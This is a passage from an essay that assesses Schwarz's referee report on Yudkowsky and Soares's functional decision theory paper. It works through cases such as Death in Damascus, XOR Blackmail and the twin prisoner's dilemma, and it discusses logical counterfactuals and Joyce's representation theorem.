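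Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the usual defences can't help Eve. She would pay even if she knew all her own desires, because the connection between paying and a sound house comes from the predictor's accuracy, not from what she wants. They say ratification doesn't help either, since she would pay even if she knew she was going to. Having decided to pay, she still thinks that refusing would mean her house has termites.

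This is correct for the infallible predictor they assume, who would foresee even a slip between Eve's decision and her act, but not for every predictor. Suppose the predictor foresees only what Eve decides, as in the ratification calculation for Newcomb's Problem. Once Eve has the letter and has decided to pay, she can be confident that her house is sound whether or not she then pays, so refusing would save her $1,000. If she has decided to refuse, she can be confident that she has termites, and paying would only cost her another $1,000. Refusing is therefore the only ratifiable act. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares call it a "trivial exercise" to swap in a fallible predictor, but the result depends on how the predictor makes mistakes.

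Schwarz's published report discusses neither of these problems. XOR Blackmail, at least, was a recent case, so his charge that the paper only revisits well-known scenarios isn't true of the public version. A defender of EDT has to either give a new answer to XOR Blackmail or accept that Eve should pay.

### Death in Damascus

The main example against CDT comes from a story that Gibbard and Harper popularized. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, as Death had planned. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death predicts perfectly where the agent will be, survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing costs $1,000. An FDT agent stays in Damascus because she will die either way and staying saves her $1,000.

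A CDT agent treats Death's location as something she can't affect. If *q* is the probability that Death will be in Damascus, her two options are worth:

- Stay: (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000
- Flee: *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

The more she expects to stay, the more confident she should be that Death will be in Damascus, and the better fleeing looks. If she leans towards fleeing, staying looks better, so neither act is ratifiable. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz leaves his students with the question of how both could be wrong when she has no other option.

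James Joyce answers that she should deliberate until both acts look equally good, which happens when *q* = 0.5005. Since Death's prediction matches her choice, she is then 50.05% likely to stay and 49.95% likely to flee, and each act seems to be worth $499,500. This is a deliberation equilibrium, because she has no reason to favour either act.

Now someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death can't predict. If she lets it choose the city, she has a 50% chance of surviving and a 50% chance of having to pay for the journey:

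$500,000 − $500 − $1 = $499,499

This is $1 less than staying or fleeing seems to be worth, so she declines. (The public text has $500,500 where this calculation has $499,500, because it counts the $1,000 as a gain from staying. The difference doesn't affect the comparison.) Declining saves her $1 but gives up the 50% chance of living that the coin offered. Without the coin she is certain to die, and she will also waste an average of $499.50 on fleeing.

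Ahmed raised the same problem in "Dicing with Death" (2014). Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, reproduces his proof, in which survival is worth 10 and using the coin carries a small fee. Under CDT, the values of the two cities always add up to 10, so the better one is worth at least 5, while the coin is worth 5 minus the fee. CDT therefore never ranks the coin first, whatever the agent believes about where Death is. Lu defends CDT by arguing that the intuition in favour of the coin is mistaken.

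### What "properly spelled out" means

Schwarz's report links to a different answer, which depends on what an agent learns about herself as she deliberates. He explains the idea in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* with a case by Andy Egan. You can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You are confident that you aren't one, and also that only a psychopath would press it. Pressing is worth −90 if you are a psychopath and 10 if you aren't, and doing nothing is worth 0. CDT seems to recommend pressing. But if you decided to press, you would have to conclude that you were a psychopath, and pressing would look terrible. If you decided against it, pressing would look good again. The equilibrium is to be 10% inclined to press, which makes the value of pressing

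0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0

Ahmed treats this approach as an alternative to CDT, but Schwarz thinks it is what CDT says about agents who can tell which way they are leaning. The ratifiability condition that Schwarz placed on CDT in 2021 works like Jeffrey's, with causal expected utility in place of news value. He called the version of CDT that relies on the agent's beliefs from before she deliberates "strawman CDT", and said he knew of nobody who had defended it. A commenter pointed out that Brad Armendt defends an orthodox view without the equilibrium condition. Schwarz replied that he objected only to giving the earlier beliefs a special status.

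For "Dicing with Death", Schwarz assumes that an undecided agent ends up in one city or the other through some process in her that looks like chance from her own point of view. Then it matters whether Death can predict that process, the coin, or both. *Dicing with death* (2017) compares the average payoffs, with survival worth 10 and a fee of *d* for the coin:

| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
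|---|---|---|
| Neither | Stay undecided: 5 | Toss the coin: 5 − *d* |
| Only the coin | Stay undecided: 5 | Go to either city: 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | Apparently stay undecided: 0 | Toss the coin: 5 − *d* |
| Both | Apparently stay undecided: 0 | Anything: 0 |

CDT does better in the first two rows, and EDT does better in the third. The third row matches Yudkowsky and Soares's example, where Death foresees everything except the truly random coin.

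Schwarz argues that on closer inspection, CDT doesn't recommend indecision there. An undecided agent knows she will die, so her state is worth 0. Going straight to either city looks better, since for all she knows she has a 50% chance of avoiding Death. But if she decides on a city, the other looks better. If she decides to toss the coin, going straight to a city seems to offer the same chance without the fee. So no choice is rational, and neither is any state of indecision, which Schwarz admits is "a little awkward".

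He also finds it intuitive, up to a point. Suppose the agent would lose her arms by tossing the coin. According to EDT, she should still toss it. But if she is confident that she will toss it, she should also think that she could go straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep her arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume one option must be rational and see that neither city is a rational choice.

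This answers part of the paper's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's agent settles into Joyce's equilibrium and then refuses the coin, but on Schwarz's version of CDT that equilibrium doesn't exist once she realises that Death can foresee how her indecision will end. He can therefore say that CDT, properly spelled out, doesn't give the bad verdict, though it doesn't give any other verdict either. He suggests adding a rule for choosing among unstable states, and by the measure he considers, the best of them is deciding to toss the coin. With that rule, CDT would recommend the same choice as Yudkowsky and Soares, but they could fairly point out that it needed the addition to do so.

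In 2021, Schwarz is less comfortable with decision theory giving no answer. He wants it to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, covering as many cases as possible. Suppose that Death always predicts correctly where an undecided agent will end up, but is only 60% reliable about straightforward decisions. An undecided agent is then certain to die, while one who simply picks a city has a 40% chance of surviving. This makes picking a city tempting, but neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz says he is "not sure" what she should do. He thinks she might face a dilemma in which every option is irrational, or decision theory might have nothing to say, or the norms might be indeterminate, or we might need a backup rule.

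His next case is worse for the ratifiability condition, because this time one act satisfies it. You can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which. If he predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will meet you there for a mildly unpleasant orgy. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in Aleppo and Damascus. If you go to Homs, another god will torture you whatever Dionysos predicted.

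| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

If you decide on either Aleppo or Damascus, the other looks better. If you decide on Homs, you should expect the gas, which makes Homs your best option. So the only ratifiable act is to go to Homs and be tortured, even though you could almost certainly have got away with the orgy.

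Schwarz says it is tempting to call this crazy, but he also sees how to defend it as he defends two-boxing, on the grounds that the gas is already in place and you can do nothing about that. He doesn't settle the matter, and considers allowing unratifiable acts in such cases. The example came three years after the report, so Yudkowsky and Soares didn't have it. But they needed an example like it, because here a committed causal decision theorist applies his own version of CDT and isn't sure he can accept the answer.

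## Missing predecessors, a borrowed theorem and the standard of clarity

In his fifth complaint, Schwarz writes that FDT closely resembles two earlier proposals and that the manuscript mentioned neither. One is Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory. The other comes from *Morals by Agreement* (1986), in which the philosopher David Gauthier tries to show that self-interested people have reason to behave morally. Schwarz thought Yudkowsky and Soares should explain how FDT relates to both.

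### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Gauthier's argument concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her "psychological twin", who reasons exactly as she does, choose in separate rooms whether to cooperate or defect. The agent's own payoffs are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

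Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets $1,000. They would have received $1,000,000 each if both had cooperated.

Gauthier calls people who maximise their own utility at every choice straightforward maximisers. Constrained maximisers cooperate with others who have the same disposition. If people can recognise each other's dispositions, constrained maximisers will get the million from each other, while straightforward maximisers will get only $1,000. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition, because no other disposition does better in dealings with similar people. Second, once you have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

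Both steps are open to doubt. According to Joseph Heath's *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996), critics have been most sceptical of Gauthier's idea that rational agents would adopt a disposition that constrains their later choices, and Gauthier doesn't specify how they would do it. It is also unclear why a useful disposition should make every resulting act rational.

An FDT agent doesn't have to acquire a disposition in a separate step. In the twin case, she reasons that her twin will reach whatever conclusion she reaches, so she compares the million dollars she gets if both cooperate with the thousand she gets if both defect, and she cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents can adopt the best predisposition "on the fly". This real difference from Gauthier is the best answer they could give to the complaint.

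But Gauthier's second problem is also a problem for FDT, as their hitchhiker case shows. An agent is dying in the desert, which would cost her the equivalent of $1,000,000. A driver will take her to the city only if she promises to pay $1,000 on arrival, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If that accuracy applies to honest and dishonest promises alike, the average losses are:

- Someone who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
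- Someone who wouldn't: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

A constrained maximiser keeps her agreement and pays the driver when she arrives. An FDT agent also pays, because if her decision procedure had told her not to, the driver would probably have left her behind. A critic can ask either agent why that matters once she is safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its agents get more of what they want. They say that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if some other theory were the correct account of rationality. Gauthier had used nearly the same test. As Greene (2018) explains in *Success-First Decision Theories*, Gauthier counts a disposition as rational if a person who has it can expect her choices to yield at least as much utility as any other disposition would. This argument therefore relies on an idea that philosophers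 had been disputing for three decades, and readers needed to know how Yudkowsky and Soares would answer the old objections.

### Fisher's critical point

Fisher presents *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* as a repair of Gauthier's view. He thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He defends his own on the grounds that it better suits the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

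Roughly, Fisher evaluates the dispositions an agent could have had at a "critical point", the last natural opportunity to shape them before the choice. In Newcomb's Problem, this point comes before the agent visits the predictor. A disposition to take one box would lead the predictor to fill box B, so one-boxing is rational.

FDT and Fisher's theory differ if the predictor made her prediction before the agent's birth, because there was then no earlier opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions. An FDT agent can reason as before, because the output of her procedure is a mathematical fact and has no date. Yudkowsky had raised this objection to Fisher in an online discussion before he wrote the FDT paper, so he knew of the theory. A defender of Fisher could move the critical point further back, but it would then concern whatever produced the agent rather than the agent herself. A paragraph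 on this in the FDT paper would have met much of Schwarz's request.

In the public version, Yudkowsky and Soares instead give a single sentence to "ideas reminiscent of FDT". They list Spohn, Christopher Meacham, Wei Dai, Gary Drescher, an earlier work by Yudkowsky, and Gauthier. The Gauthier reference is to a 1994 article, not *Morals by Agreement*, and Fisher is missing. The public version thus acknowledges predecessors, but it doesn't compare FDT with any of the theories on the list.

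Schwarz made part of this comparison himself in his 2022 post on binding. If you knew you were about to face Newcomb's Problem and could bind yourself, before the prediction, to take one box, you obviously should. Spohn goes further and suggests that we should bind ourselves in advance even if we don't expect to face the problem. One could then drop the binding and tell agents to choose whatever successful agents are disposed to choose. Schwarz says this leads to a family of theories that includes Fisher's, FDT, and one that Meacham considers. He rejects the first move from binding to choosing. In his view, a rational agent might take one box because she had bound herself, but she couldn't rationally *decide* to take it.

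### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

An agent who supposes she has a different disposition is supposing something possible. Schwarz asks why FDT doesn't use this kind of supposition too. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is true of only some agents. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have, and Schwarz couldn't find their reason.

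The public version discusses a similar alternative, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor predicts her *actual* function, so the agent would still have to imagine that function giving a different output. This isn't convincing for Newcomb's Problem, because if the agent had used a different function all along, the predictor would have studied that one. The reply works better in the twin case. If we suppose only that one twin uses a different function, the other still uses the old one and may still defect. To change both choices, we have to suppose something about the function they share.

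Schwarz's second complaint is that the paper barely explains how such impossible suppositions work. He points out that mathematicians make them in proofs by contradiction. For example, they suppose that there is a largest prime, multiply all the primes together, add one, and show that there must be a larger prime. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, including the contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, then if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square, so an agent couldn't use these suppositions to compare her options.

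Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this result by adapting Pearl's graphs. Their formula for FDT is

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's beliefs, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is her observations, and V is the value of the outcome. She sets the output of her procedure directly in the graph, as Pearl does with an act, and picks the output with the highest expected value. A false supposition changes only what the arrows connect to it, so no contradiction like the round square arises.

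It is now hard to say which arrows belong in the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares connect the agent's procedure to the prediction in Newcomb's Problem, but not to the cancer in the smoking lesion. These choices are plausible, but they determine what FDT recommends and don't follow from any general rule. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that it isn't clear how to construct such a graph, or even whether Pearl's framework is suitable. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

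Yudkowsky and Soares are nevertheless optimistic, and call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled conjectures, and that ordinary people can think about how their actions affect other people's predictions. The first comparison helps only up to a point, because not knowing whether a conjecture is true is different from supposing that something you know to be true is false. They say that an FDT agent facing Newcomb's Problem will be almost certain that her procedure outputs "one box". She still has to suppose that it outputs "both boxes" and work out what the predictor would have done.

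Suppose that FDT outputs B in one problem and B′ in another. Schwarz also asks whether, if we imagine that it outputs A in the first problem, we may assume that it still outputs B′ in the second. If not, FDT might recommend an act because of the advantages of doing something else in a different situation.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows why this question matters. An agent values getting fit at $1,000,000 and each skipped gym visit at $1,000. Getting fit would take a few dozen visits, and forty would cost her only $40,000, but a CDT agent keeps skipping because going today won't make her go next week. An FDT agent goes, because she expects to make the same choice next week if nothing relevant has changed. Next week, however, she will have different memories and observations, so her procedure will have a different input. The formula changes only the output for today's input.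 To get the result they want, Yudkowsky and Soares need a further arrow from today's output to next week's, and they don't say how similar two decisions must be before we draw one.

### Joyce's theorem

Philosophers defend decision theories by appealing to representation theorems as well as to intuitions about cases. These theorems show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. If the conditions are reasonable, this is a reason to think that rational agents maximise expected utility. In his third complaint, Schwarz says it would be nice to know which of CDT's conditions on preference Yudkowsky and Soares reject, and to see a theorem for FDT. He regards both as optional, but is bothered by their claim that they can take over a theorem from James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999).

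Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Joyce's theorem broadly covers agents who maximise expected utility relative to *some* way of supposing their acts, and leaves open which way is correct. Joyce himself says that CDT and EDT agree about how to value prospects but disagree about the "epistemic perspective" from which an agent should evaluate her acts. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that FDT simply adds a third perspective. If they were right, they would also have an answer to Schwarz's first question, because FDT would not need to reject any of the theorem's conditions on preference.

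Schwarz doubts that the theorem leaves this much open, because Joyce still requires an agent's probabilities to be coherent under a supposition. Let M be the basic facts of arithmetic together with the definition of FDT, and let S be the false claim that FDT outputs "both boxes" in Newcomb's Problem. M entails that S is false. An agent who supposes S while remaining certain of M has these probabilities:

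- P(S) = 1, because she is supposing it
- P(M) = 1, because she is still certain of it
- P(not S) = 1, because M entails it

But P(S) and P(not S) must add up to 1, and here they add up to 2. She could avoid this by giving up her certainty about arithmetic, but Schwarz thinks that we can't tell what follows if she is no longer sure whether 0 = 1.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that their agents use much smaller models. In the graph for Newcomb's Problem, the output of the agent's procedure is a variable like any other, and there is no variable for the axioms of arithmetic. If the agent supposes that the output is "one box", box B has a 99% chance of being full and a 1% chance of being empty. These probabilities add up to 1, so the calculation is coherent within the graph. Yudkowsky and Soares would still have to show that such a model meets the rest of Joyce's conditions, which they don't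 try to do.

Schwarz's other doubt concerns blackmail. Joyce's theorem requires that an agent who supposes an act is certain that she performs it, but an agent who supposes that FDT recommends refusing will probably never get the chance to refuse. Schwarz says these two problems conflict with the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem.

The problem with blackmail is easier to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares could apply the theorem to the supposition that the agent's *procedure outputs* "refuse", which is certainly true in every scenario she considers under it. That wouldn't solve the coherence problem, since the supposition may still be mathematically false. They could plausibly avoid both problems by using Schwarz's supposition about what kind of agent she is, which could be true. But they would then have to give up their treatment of twins or find another way to get it, and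 their theory would be much closer to Fisher's. They have given a reason to hope for a theorem about FDT, but they haven't shown that Joyce's theorem applies to it.

### Measuring performance

Schwarz's fourth complaint is about the FDT paper's repeated claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. Greene clarifies the dispute by comparing decision theorists to experimenters, who vary one thing and observe its effect on another. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing does better if we vary the agent's *act* and hold the prediction fixed, but one-boxing does better if we vary her *decision theory* and let the predictor respond to it. Greene prefers the second experiment, because it's odd to treat rationality as a hindrance, like bad luck or false beliefs. A causal decision theorist can accept both results and say that only the first tells us how to act.

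Schwarz illustrates the same difficulty with a case he calls Procreation. You are deciding whether to have a child, which would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, you might never have been born, and you would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends having a child. A CDT agent with the same father has no children and lives a better life.

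A defender of FDT can object that this comparison is unfair, because the CDT agent benefits from having a father who followed FDT. We could give each agent a father who followed her own theory:

| | Father followed FDT | Father followed the agent's theory |
|---|---|---|
| FDT agent | Exists, but is miserable | Exists, but is miserable |
| CDT agent | Exists and is happier | May well not exist |

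CDT does better in the first column and FDT in the second. To decide which column matters, we need a view about what an agent should treat as depending on her decision, which is what the theories disagree about.

One commenter on the report argued that the cases where FDT does worse are logically impossible, since a perfect blackmailer would never threaten an FDT agent. Schwarz replied that he had always meant predictors who can make mistakes. He accepted that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test. He admits he can't prove that his test is the right one.

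Greene tries to make the idea of a fair test more precise by requiring that the rewards and punishments not essentially refer to the agent's decision theory. This excludes a prize for following EDT but allows Newcomb's Problem, where the predictor cares only about what people choose. It also seems to allow Newcomb's Revenge, where FDT agents do worse, so Yudkowsky and Soares still need their separate restriction to behaviour in the dilemma at hand.

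A commenter on the 2022 post offered a more practical defence, arguing that people often reward trustworthiness, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz answered that such examples may rely on too simple a picture of what people want. Real people care about each other, their integrity and their reputation, so they can have good reason to cooperate under CDT too. He had already said in his report that to build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about others. This answer works for many everyday cases but, as he concedes, it doesn't show that a *selfish* CDT agent would do well.

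The philosopher William MacAskill raised a related objection to the paper in 2019. CDT and EDT are usually meant as criteria of rightness, which specify what makes an act rational, while Yudkowsky and Soares often seem to be looking for the best decision procedure, a method for an agent to follow. The two needn't conflict, since a causal decision theorist can think two-boxing is rational and still want to build an agent that takes one box. MacAskill therefore found it odd that the paper compares the theories as rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares address this in the public version, where they note that some causal decision theorists accept that, by CDT's own standard, agents should stop using it. They reply that they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory endorses. This clarifies their position, but readers who use the word differently will want an argument for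 it.

### Was it clear enough?

Some defenders of FDT have answered Schwarz's cases but not his questions about how the theory works. He thinks the questions matter because, without answers, FDT is an underdeveloped sketch and not yet a theory like CDT or EDT. This is fair to FDT as a general theory, but goes too far if it means that FDT has no definite implications for particular cases. Given a graph for the blackmail case, we can calculate exactly when an FDT agent will pay. Schwarz himself relies on such results when he calls FDT's advice insane.

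Schwarz's exchange with another defender shows why presentation matters. In a reply that a reader quoted under the report, the defender suggested that if you refuse to pay a blackmailer, you are probably only a hypothetical version of yourself, in a scenario that never happens. Schwarz answered that he is certain he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He thought the defender probably meant that people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. But he had already questioned the relevance of that claim, and restating it in terms of hypothetical people didn't supply an argument.

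One can also read the referee's recommendation more favourably than the rejection suggests, because a recommendation to revise and resubmit is a sign of promise at a journal that rejects almost everything it receives. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares later published their companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in the *Journal of Philosophy*. They acknowledge in the abstract that a full specification of FDT will require a theory of logical counterfactuals, so Schwarz's central question about impossible suppositions was still open when a leading philosophy journal accepted their defence of the theory.
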